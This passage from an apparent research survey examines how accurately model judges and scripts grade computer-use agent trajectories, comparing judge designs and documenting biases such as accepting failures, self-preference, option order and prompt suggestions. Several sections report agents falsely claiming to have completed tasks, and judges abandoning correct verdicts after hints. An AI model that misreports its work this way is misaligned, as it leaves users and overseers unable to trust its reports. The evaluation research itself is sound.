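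Even ranking tasks by difficulty becomes hard once agents solve nearly all of them, because tasks that every agent solves have the same failure rate of zero. OpenAI's audit suggests that a growing share of the tasks agents still fail may be faulty, so a regression trained on recent results might predict which tests are unfair rather than which tasks are difficult. Better agents may also struggle with different tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson note that large projects may have been difficult for their agent because of how it searches for files, and that an agent with another search method might have less trouble.

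Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found signs that difficulty ratings based on people's results are more stable than those based on models' results. They trained simple programs to predict a problem's difficulty from a language model's internal activations. The Spearman correlation between predictions and ratings reached 0.88 for competition problems rated by people's success and 0.58 for school maths problems rated by models' success. As a small model improved through training, the ratings based on people's success became easier to predict from its activations, while those based on models' success became harder to predict. But the two sets of problems also differ in other ways, and neither includes agent tasks.

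Since difficulty depends on the agent, a builder could also ask the agent how difficult a task is. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions and rate their own effort, ability and confidence, among other things. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted wrong answers better than confidence did. On average, each model's best rating had an AUC 7 to 10 points higher than its confidence rating, although choosing the best rating after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. The models mostly rated themselves after answering, so the method would need changes before a builder could use it to select tasks in advance.

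ADeLe, a set of annotated test questions, describes what a task demands without reference to who can do it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and domain knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a negligible demand, to "5+", for a demand beyond the highest level the rubric describes (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). Applying the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks produced 289,944 labels.

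When a better model comes out, a question's demands stay the same, and only the model's ability on each scale needs a new estimate. Zhou and colleagues train a program to predict success on new tasks and benchmarks from these demands and a rating of how hard an answer is to guess. Using 18 numbers also avoids assuming that all agents find tasks hard in the same order. A model with broad knowledge and weak reasoning can fail a logic puzzle that a less knowledgeable model solves. But ADeLe's items are text questions, and a computer-use agent can also fail because it misreads a screen or loses track of its progress after fifty steps.

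## How often do models misjudge whether an agent succeeded?

The best judges of 2026 misjudge roughly one trajectory in ten, close to the error rate of a single human labeller. Weaker judges get a quarter to a half wrong, often because they accept failures. Scripts, by contrast, tend to reject solutions that work.

### What a judge sees

A model acting as judge receives the instruction and a record of the attempt, usually writes out some reasoning, and then answers "success" or "failure". The record is often too long to show in full. Suppose an agent spends 90 steps renaming sixty photos by date, and the last screenshot shows every photo named with a date. Only the thirtieth screenshot, where the agent opened a photo's properties, shows that it used the date the file was last changed instead of the date the photo was taken. A judge that sees only the last screenshot can't catch this mistake,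 and one that also reads the agent's reasoning may be misled by a confident statement that the dates are right.

Builders therefore have to choose what to pass on. The table compares five judges described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025).

| Judge | Screens | Actions | Agent's own account | Form of the verdict |
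|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 | No | Final answer | Success or failure |
| Agent Eval Refine | Last one | Yes | Reasoning | Success or failure |
| AgentRewardBench's simplified judge | Last one, as an image or as text | Yes | Reasoning | Success, side effects and repetition |
| WebJudge | Those it rates as relevant | Yes | None | Success or failure, after listing key points |
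| Universal Verifier | Those most relevant to each criterion | Yes | Final answer | Scored rubric, then success or failure |

Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced WebJudge in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a threshold.
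3. It reads the instruction, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

Xue and colleagues left out the agent's final answer because it often contains false claims. The second step calls the model once per screenshot, so they trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do that step more cheaply.

The Universal Verifier begins with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in the same call tends to choose criteria that suit what the agent did. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each one. It reports a process score, the points earned divided by the points available, and a separate verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the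 task done.

For the photo task, a rubric might give 4 points for choosing the right date, 4 for renaming all sixty files and 2 for using one format. The agent that used the wrong date would score 0.6 for process and fail on outcome. On a website, an agent that did everything right until a login page blocked it could get full marks for process but still fail on outcome.

Some designs shorten the record more simply. Xie and colleagues select key screenshots as WebJudge does, but also shrink them from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 960 × 480, which could make a file name hard to read. Other designs take screenshots at regular intervals and may miss an important one.

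### Scripts make different mistakes

A script that inspects files or settings can't be misled by what the agent says about its work, but it can fail a valid attempt. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people checked every attempt that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed and found no false successes. Of the attempts by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that the scripts had failed, one annotator judged 37 valid and another judged 35 valid, with 34 in common. If the agent attempted all of OSWorld's 369 tasks, these errors lowered its measured success rate by nine or ten percentage points. In one case, the agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few other names, such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

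Scripts that grade web tasks did worse when Lù and colleagues compared them with expert labels. They had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the real successes. One task was to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the script accepted only the park's name.

A script's quality depends on the task and on who wrote it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that scripts matched human labels 94.6% of the time on tasks from AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, and a judge using GPT-5-mini did so 92.2% of the time. Machine-generated scripts seem less reliable. In *SCALECUA* (2026), experts agreed with such scripts on 82.5% of 160 trajectories, and on 78.0% of those from OSWorld's applications. Scripts can also be too lenient, as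 *Veritas* found for customer-service tasks.

Models used to find scripts' mistakes can disagree with each other about half the time. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled 150 trajectories. For each recorded failure, they decided whether the agent had failed, the script had rejected a valid result, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. The two models disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74 of the 150 cases, and people had to review all of them.

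### Judges against expert labels

AgentRewardBench was an early large test of judges for web agents. Six researchers who work on such agents labelled 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four models and run on five benchmarks. A second expert labelled part of the set and agreed on success 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 judges, six of which are in the table. The last column, calculated as recall divided by precision, shows how many successes each judge reported for every 100 that the experts found.

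| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o, simplified judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simplified judge | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Agent Eval Refine with a screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 106 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, simplified judge | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| GPT-4o mini, simplified judge | 61.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
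| NNetNav (judges text summaries of each change) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each accepted were failures. The trajectories that the scripts accepted made better training examples because fewer of them were failures. But the scripts underestimated the agents' success rate by a third, while the GPT-4o judge overestimated it by a fifth.

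The results also depended heavily on the tasks. The GPT-4o judge's precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, which has 18 basic tasks in one business application, but 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images.

An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that these judges relied mostly on what the agent wrote and did. When GPT-4o mini saw the last screenshot, its precision was 64.5% and its recall was 78.3%. Without any view of the final page, they fell only to 60.7% and 73.9%. Precision was lower with both the screenshot and a text version of the page than with the screenshot alone.

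This reliance explains several of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe. In one case, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked for a box of cereal to be bought, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart, yet the judge stated that the agent had bought it. The judges were even worse at detecting side effects, such as unwanted purchases, and about 93% of GPT-4o mini's warnings about side effects were wrong in every version of the experiment.

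Some of the expert labels may be wrong too. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that the experts had marked as successes and considered eight failures under their own guidelines. If the original labels are too generous, the judges' true precision is lower than the table shows, and strict judges have missed fewer real successes than their recall suggests.

### One judge, two very different scores

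Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled every attempt by six agents, and a third resolved disagreements. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels on 85.7% of attempts, and WebVoyager's older judge agreed on 78.7%. The older judge became much less accurate on long attempts, while WebJudge stayed fairly accurate up to 80 steps.

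On average, people judged 39% of these attempts successful, and WebJudge judged 35% successful. These rates and the 85.7% agreement imply that WebJudge had a precision of about 85%, a recall of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.69. On AgentRewardBench, its precision was 82.0%, well above that of the 12 earlier judges. The higher precision came with lower recall, about 58% on the WebArena tasks based on the published success rates.

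WebJudge did much worse when Rosset and colleagues tested it on 106 other attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. Fara-7B, a small computer-use model, made these attempts, and outside annotators labelled them. The table shows each judge's results, with precision calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Model | Accuracy | Kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
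| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 48% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 64% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% | 30% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% | 34% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% | 62% |

WebJudge's accuracy with o4-mini fell from 85.7% to 64% on tasks from the same benchmark. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but the agent, the annotators and the definition of success had all changed. For instance, Rosset and colleagues count an unrequested side effect as a failure, even if the agent did everything the user asked.

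The success rate of the agent matters as well. If b is the share of attempts that succeed, R the judge's recall and F the share of failures it accepts, its precision is

P = Rb / (Rb + F(1 − b))

Fara-7B succeeded on about 16% of these 106 attempts. The Universal Verifier accepted only 8% of the failures, but failures were so common that they made up nearly two-fifths of everything it accepted. On a second set of 140 attempts, about 57% were successes and the verifier accepted only 1% of the failures, so about 99% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. Training examples collected from a weak agent are therefore likely to include more false successes than the judge's published error rates suggest. The accuracy figures also need caution, because labelling every attempt in the first set a failure would be about 84% accurate.

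Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's lead to its design, arguing that the older judges improved only modestly when given GPT-5.2. This is fair for the 140 attempts, where WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33 with the newer model. But on the 106 attempts in the table, the newer model nearly tripled the kappa of WebVoyager's judge. The design still accounts for the remaining gap, because all three judges in that comparison used GPT-5.2.

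After giving their own verdicts, the annotators saw the verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their answers, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. Some of the changes were surely corrections, because the verifier had identified a specific failure that the annotator had missed. Others may reflect people's tendency to accept a model's suggestion, which Schroeder and colleagues measured.

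### Judging phone tasks

Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 phone-agent trajectories from six benchmarks and 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each trajectory independently, then discussed disagreements. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and 53% of the final labels were "success", so accuracy is easier to interpret here than for Fara-7B.

Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9% across six judging methods, each tested with five models. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with the simplest method, which shows the judge the agent's actions and 48 screenshots taken at regular intervals. Its score is higher than the 88.4% agreement between people, but this comparison makes the judge look better than it was. By the calculation used earlier for SWE-chat, the average annotator matched the final labels on up to about 94% of trajectories, so the judge was probably about three points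 less accurate.

More elaborate methods were not reliably more accurate. The two weakest were versions of the same purpose-built judge, one of which looks only at the final state. Among the other four methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method only 11%. This seems to contradict Rosset and colleagues, but the Universal Verifier was not tested, and a web agent's history may be harder to sample than a phone agent's.

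A GPT-5-mini judge was more accurate with fewer, sharper screenshots. At about equal cost, it was right 91.2% of the time with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, and 86.6% of the time with 192 at a sixty-fourth. With only three full-size screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%, so reading the agent's account isn't always harmful, at least for a judge that also sees the screenshots.

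Different models made different kinds of error. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for trajectories that at least four of five methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini they found 48, of which 30 were successes that the judges rejected, often because the judges relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL they found 78, of which 71 were failures that the judges accepted. In these, the agent had typically ignored a condition, such as choosing the nearest car park, or had done only part of the task. Only 22 trajectories were on both lists, so a second judge from another model family could catch many of these errors.

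### Judging every step

A verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't show where an agent went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 67,264 human labels on the individual steps of 305 desktop tasks, which contain 2,814 subgoals. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. For every step, the annotator identified the subgoal the agent was pursuing, then judged whether the subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps independently before discussing them with the annotator.

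The judge receives the entire trajectory in one request, which can contain hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of this size, so the study doesn't compare them with Claude or Gemini. These are the scores of the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting:

| What the labeller decides | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal a step pursues | 98.4 | 97.0 |
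| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Average of the four step-level scores | 95.4 | 82.0 |
| Whether each subgoal was completed in the end | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Share of the task's subgoals completed | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The first five rows are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers. An answer counts only if the labeller got the previous question right, so the completion score excludes the most confusing steps.

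The judge, Sol, was almost as good as the reviewer at recognising finished subgoals, but much worse at recognising impossible ones. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for Sol. With reasoning switched off, Sol marked 9.7% as infeasible and scored higher on feasibility, so reasoning made this judgement worse. An impossible subgoal may still look achievable to a judge because the menu option it requires could always be in the next submenu.

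The last row is 100 minus the average error in the estimated share of subgoals completed, so Sol's estimate was off by seven percentage points on average. It doesn't measure accuracy on whole tasks. The benchmark ranks agents by a stricter measure, the share of tasks in which they complete every feasible subgoal. Sol judged 94.1% of subgoals correctly. If errors were independent, then with 9.2 subgoals per task, Sol would judge every subgoal correctly in 0.941^9.2 ≈ 57% of tasks, and the reviewer in 66%. The real figures are probably higher, because each subgoal depends on the one before and errors are likely to fall in the same tasks.

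Judging all the tasks cost about $250 with Sol. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost about $15 and judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly. Luna scored only 52.8 for recognising progress, but a builder who only needs to know which subgoals an agent completed could reasonably use it.

### Checks by a benchmark's own builders

Researchers who introduce benchmarks and training sets often run a small test of their own judge. Xie and colleagues found that the judge in AgentSynth was right on 88 of 100 trajectories. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training trajectories for agents that work through the screen, reports that its judge agreed with people on 87 of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three experts on 86 of 100 in Ma, Feng and colleagues' *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in which agents use images and software tools. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports the highest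 agreement for its judge, 97.0%, with a kappa of 0.94.

These figures are well above WebJudge's 64% in the outside test, but WebJudge's builders had also reported about 86%. For several reasons, a judge is likely to do better in its builders' own test than in an outside one.

Some judges answer easier questions, which leave less room for disagreement than a verdict on whether an agent succeeded at a long, open-ended task. *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web agents can use a person's browsing history. Its judge gives separate yes-or-no answers about whether the agent did the basic task and whether it applied the user's preferences. For the first answer, the judge looks only at the final page and ignores the user's preferences. A separate program checks whether the agent visited the right websites.

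Builders also tend to adjust the judge until it works on their own data. Rosset and colleagues' verifier went through 32 versions in three weeks, and its kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. Ma and colleagues compared three models and kept the one that agreed best with their experts. Like choosing a prompt, this inflates the final score if the judge is scored on the same trajectories used to adjust or select it.

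Most of the samples are small. For AgentSynth's 88 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so the three similar scores don't show that any of these judges is better than the others. CUA-Universe used a larger sample. Without seeing the judge's scores, three annotators labelled 480 trajectories the judge had accepted and 480 it had rejected. Of the accepted trajectories, 475 were complete successes and five were partial successes, while 25 of the rejected ones were complete successes. The judge's high score is therefore well supported for CUA-Universe's 16 applications, but not for others.

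The human labels may also contain the same mistakes as the judge's verdicts. ANCHOR's annotators did not see the judge's verdict, but they worked from the same recorded trajectory as the judge. If no screenshot in the photo task shows which date the agent used, the annotator and the judge could both accept a wrong date and count as agreeing. AgentRewardBench's experts could open the website itself when the screenshots weren't enough. AgentSynth's evaluators had to say whether the judge's verdict was correct, which suggests that they saw it before deciding.

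A single agreement figure can also fail to show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Ma and colleagues' judge passed 34 of the 100 trajectories, while the experts passed 44. Only two of the judge's passes were wrong, so its precision was 94% and its recall 73%. Much of this strictness probably comes from requiring a trajectory to meet all five criteria: completing the task, following instructions, using tools properly, avoiding side effects and giving accurate information. If the judge wrongly failed a good trajectory on each criterion 6% of the time, independently, it would reject 1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 27% of good trajectories, which matches the share it rejected. The success rates in that benchmark are therefore probably too low.

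Unlike most builders, Xie and colleagues also tested their judge on deliberate near misses. They added a small error to successful results, such as saving the file in a similar but wrong folder. The judge wrongly accepted 12% of these altered results, and correctly accepted 94% of results with harmless changes, such as a resized window. This kind of test doesn't require labelling new trajectories, but it covers only the mistakes that the builder thinks of.

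### The best judges in late 2026

Judges have improved considerably since AgentRewardBench, where none of the first 12 exceeded 70% precision. On phone tasks, the best combination is correct about 91% of the time, compared with at most 94% for an average annotator. On desktop subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol is 1.5 points behind a human reviewer. On web tasks, the Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 is about the same as the 0.53 to 0.57 between human annotators, although this similarity reflects how often people disagree as much as how well the verifier performs. None of these evaluations includes newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which Aggarwal and Hu used to check tests for programming tasks.

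The remaining errors are partly due to missing evidence. Some of the successes that the phone judges rejected involved changes that no screenshot showed, so a better model couldn't have seen them either. *Agentic Reward Modeling* proposes a judge that operates the computer itself to collect evidence. For the photo task, it could open a few of the renamed files and compare their names with the dates stored inside.

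## Which biases recur in model labels?

A labeller is biased if its errors tend in one direction, so averaging over many tasks doesn't remove them. As noted above, models often add categories and squeeze time estimates towards the middle. Many judges also accept failed attempts, and their verdicts shift towards a conclusion that the prompt suggests. There is good evidence that judges of chat answers favour their own model family, but the few tests on agent tasks have found no clear sign of this. The size and even the direction of a bias depend on the model, so replacing the judge can give very different results for the same agent.

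### Accepting failed attempts

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) define agreement bias as a judge's tendency to accept flawed work and write reasoning that justifies it. They tested judges on about 1,300 trajectories from VisualWebArena and OSWorld. The judges saw screenshots and actions but not the text the agents wrote, so trust in the agents' claims can't explain the bias.

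The table covers VisualWebArena, and its reference labels come from the benchmark's scripts after the researchers repaired them. The repaired scripts matched human labels 98% of the time on a separate set of trajectories. In each cell, the first figure is for an ordinary judge and the second is for the same model with the researchers' remedy.

| Judge | Failures recognised | Successes recognised | Overestimate of success rate (points) |
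|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26% → 42% | 91% → 84% | 36 → 28 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 31% → 62% | 94% → 84% | 35 → 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% → 71% | 90% → 84% | 26 → 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% → 71% | 88% → 86% | 22 → 12 |
| GPT-5 | 71% → 81% | 83% → 81% | 8 → 1 |

In one case, an agent had to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature. It put an item in the cart without comparing prices or checking out, and the judge still accepted the attempt.

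The remedy, self-grounded verification, has two steps:

1. The judge receives only the instruction and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task.
2. It then receives the whole trajectory and evaluates it with that description in view.

An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests why the separation matters. When the model wrote the description and the verdict in a single response, it recognised 49% of failures, barely above the original 47%. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised this to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first step raised it to 71%. The model apparently had the knowledge needed to do the tasks, but when its input included the attempt, it described the tasks to fit what the agent had done. For the photo task, a judge that starts from the instruction might note that cameras store the date inside the file, before it processes sixty neat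 file names based on another date.

The remedy also makes judges reject more real successes. Some of these rejections are defensible, because the scripts accept an agent that buys the first search result without checking whether it is the cheapest. On OSWorld, the remedy raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised from 63% to 81%. But OSWorld's scripts sometimes reject valid work, so some of the verdicts counted as lenient there may be correct.

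An agent's closing message can make a judge more lenient. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), three judges rated how complete failed attempts at τ²-bench customer-service tasks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent claimed to have finished than when it admitted that it hadn't.

To test the effect of the message, Advani removed it and had five judges distinguish false claims from real successes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUC rose from 0.576 to 0.640, where 0.5 is guessing, but the average gain across the judges was only 0.03. An average gain that small could be chance, since the comparison used about 200 trajectories. A checklist of completion criteria did not help on average. The message is therefore at most part of the problem, and the rest of a failed attempt can also look like a success.

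Advani did better with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on word counts from labelled attempts, which reached an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If people could review a tenth of the attempts, the classifier would direct them to 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, its AUC fell to 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a builder would need labelled examples from each kind of work.

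Another remedy is to have the judge inspect the application directly. On OSWorld tasks, *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that such a judge accepted 13.9% of failures, compared with 27.9% for a judge that looked at screenshots. The first judge reached a verdict in only 78% of cases, and the rest counted as failures, which automatically lowers its acceptance rate. The published scores imply that it accepted about 17% of the failures on which it did reach a verdict. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, unless the undecided cases were the hardest.

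### Favouring the judge's own model family

A judge may prefer text that resembles its own because the style is familiar. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a gold score for each answer from the judge's score and counts only the difference as self-preference.

Many judges, but not all, favour their own answers on chat and other text tasks. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controls for quality, found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. On a chat benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrated their own answers by as much as 38% relative to other judges, while others overrated them by as much as 90%.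 Among judges that also read images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias on medical questions. The judges seem to have favoured their own answers without being told whose they were. They also favoured answers from their own model family, but that calculation includes each judge's own answers, so it can't show whether the preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by never letting a judge score its own output.

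An agent's trajectory is mostly screenshots and clicks, so a judge has less style to recognise than in a chat answer. Andrade and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of how a judge treats agents built on its own model family and on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged agents built on Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, which succeeded on 33% and 31% of tasks respectively. It recognised 63% of each agent's failures and overestimated both success rates by 20 points.

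In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a judge favours models from its own family. Their benchmark has 133 tasks in 26 specially built iPhone apps, filled with one fictional user's messages, payments and bookings. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, is given every screenshot and action, along with the agent's final answer. Two of the agents it judges also use OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.4 Mini.

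The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge 511 of these two agents' trajectories again. Gemini passed more of them than GPT-5.4 Mini did in all four groups, by an average of 3.0 percentage points, whereas it should have passed fewer if GPT-5.4 Mini favoured its own family. Gemini also passed fewer of Claude Opus 4.6's trajectories than GPT-5.4 Mini did, so it was not simply the more lenient judge.

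People labelled 32 trajectories by a GPT-5.4 Mini agent and 32 by a Gemini agent. On the GPT-5.4 Mini agent's trajectories, Gemini agreed with people slightly more than GPT-5.4 Mini did (a kappa of 0.66 against 0.60), a difference of one verdict. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 11 of these trajectories, while people passed 13. On the Gemini agent's trajectories, it passed 13 and people passed 15. Compared with people, GPT-5.4 Mini was therefore equally strict with both agents, although samples this small could miss a modest preference for its own family.

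### Order of the options

A model that compares two options may tend to choose whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. To measure this, a researcher can present each pair in both orders. The right answer stays the same, so if the model changes its answer, exactly one of its two answers is correct. Let q be the share of pairs on which the answer changes, and A_c the accuracy on the remaining pairs. The overall accuracy is then

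A = (1 − q) × A_c + q/2

If the order of the two options decides a model's answer on 30% of pairs, and half of those answers are right by chance, then a model that is right on 80% of the other pairs has an overall accuracy of 71%. A builder can ask about each pair in both orders and treat the pair as undecided if the answer changes. This doubles the number of requests and leaves some pairs without a label, but it removes the labels that depend on the order.

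Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used this design in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, asking seven open-weight models which question in each of 1,200 pairs from medical licensing exams was harder for examinees. They also tested giving the models a written rubric. Claude Opus 5 had derived the rubric from questions of known difficulty, and had limited some of the rules after seeing pairs on which its own answers changed with the order of the questions. The seven models were more sensitive to question order with the rubric than without it.

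It is unclear whether order affects difficulty ratings for agent tasks as much as it does for exam questions. For outcome labels, Andrade and colleagues shuffled or reversed the evaluation criteria in some of their 28 prompt versions, and the judges remained lenient, so order doesn't explain agreement bias. It could still change the label in close cases. For category labels, a builder can shuffle the list of categories, label a sample again and count how many labels change.

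### Wording of the prompt

A prompt that hints at an answer can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files. Each judge evaluated an attempt three times, and the researchers recorded the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a remark in the prompt that an earlier reviewer had reached the opposite conclusion. The remark overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the dataset, and even a hesitant remark overturned about one in ten.

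In 67% to 75% of the cases where two Claude judges abandoned a correct verdict, the judge had investigated the attempt and written down the right conclusion, then given the suggested verdict anyway. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often on attempts they had examined for longer. Those attempts may have been harder to judge, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that more investigation would help. Schroeder and colleagues found that people make a similar error when they review a model's suggested labels.

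In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, telling the judge that an attempt contained a certain error had a much larger effect than asking it to check for one. Builders should therefore ask a judge to check for errors instead of telling it what to expect, and should keep verdicts from earlier filters out of the prompt. Brown and colleagues also tried simple countermeasures. With these, remarks overturned fewer correct verdicts, though still some, but also corrected fewer wrong ones.

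The answer options in a prompt also affect the labels. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 36% of failures when it could answer only "success" or "failure", and 47% when it could also choose "partial success", which Andrade and colleagues counted as failure. Asking for a confidence score did not solve the problem. The model gave 74% of the trajectories a score of at least 0.9, so raising the threshold could do little to separate good attempts from bad ones. Adjusting the scores with a standard statistical method raised the share of failures recognised from 37% to only 40%.

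### Replacing the judge

Models differ in how leniently they grade, so changing the judge can change an agent's measured success rate even when the agent stays the same. In Andrade and colleagues' test on VisualWebArena, replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with GPT-5 as the judge would have lowered the same agent's measured success rate by 27 points.

Jang and colleagues compared six judges on 128 trajectories from an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6. Four annotators divided the trajectories among themselves and decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

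| Judge | Trajectories passed | Pass rate | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 35.2% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 50 | 39.1% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45 | 35.2% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 30.5% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 35.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26 | 20.3% | 0.51 |
| Human annotators | 52 | 40.6% | n/a |

One table in the paper gives the human annotators' pass rate as 35.2%, or 45 trajectories, which doesn't match the models' error counts. GPT-5.4 passed 26 trajectories, with one false pass and 27 false rejections, so the annotators must have passed 26 − 1 + 27 = 52. The error counts for GPT-5.4 Mini give the same number.

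GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the attempts that people considered successful. A benchmark that used it as the judge would have reported half the success rate that people found. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, from the same company, was among the best judges, so a model's size and maker don't reliably predict how well it judges. Jang and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's errors as systematic but do not establish the cause. GPT-5.4 may have interpreted the prompt's requirement for "clear evidence" that each criterion was met more strictly than the other models did.

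All six judges passed fewer attempts than people did, which is the opposite of agreement bias. Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own attempts but passed fewer than any other judge except GPT-5.4, which is further evidence against a strong self-preference on agent tasks. However, only one person labelled each attempt, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be human errors.

Whether the model was too lenient or too strict also depended on the tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini made three errors on single-app tasks, all wrong passes, and five on tasks that span several apps, all wrong rejections. These counts are small, but they suggest that adding longer tasks to a benchmark could make a lenient judge strict.

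Changing the procedure can have a similar effect. Jang and colleagues also had the judge examine each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step appeared to meet it. The judge then wrongly accepted 188 of 1,094 criteria, compared with 79 when it saw the whole trajectory. Every extra step is another chance for a false acceptance. If each step had an independent 1% chance of one, a criterion that the agent never met would pass 29% of the time over 34 steps (1 − 0.99^34 ≈ 0.29).

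Replacing the judge made much less difference in *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark uses iOSWorld's apps for 130 requests that leave out details, such as a restaurant booking with no time or party size. Claude Sonnet 5 judged attempts by seven agents, and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged them all again. The two judges agreed on 96.4% of attempts (kappa 0.92). On 100 of the attempts, Claude's verdicts matched human ones 97.0% of the time.

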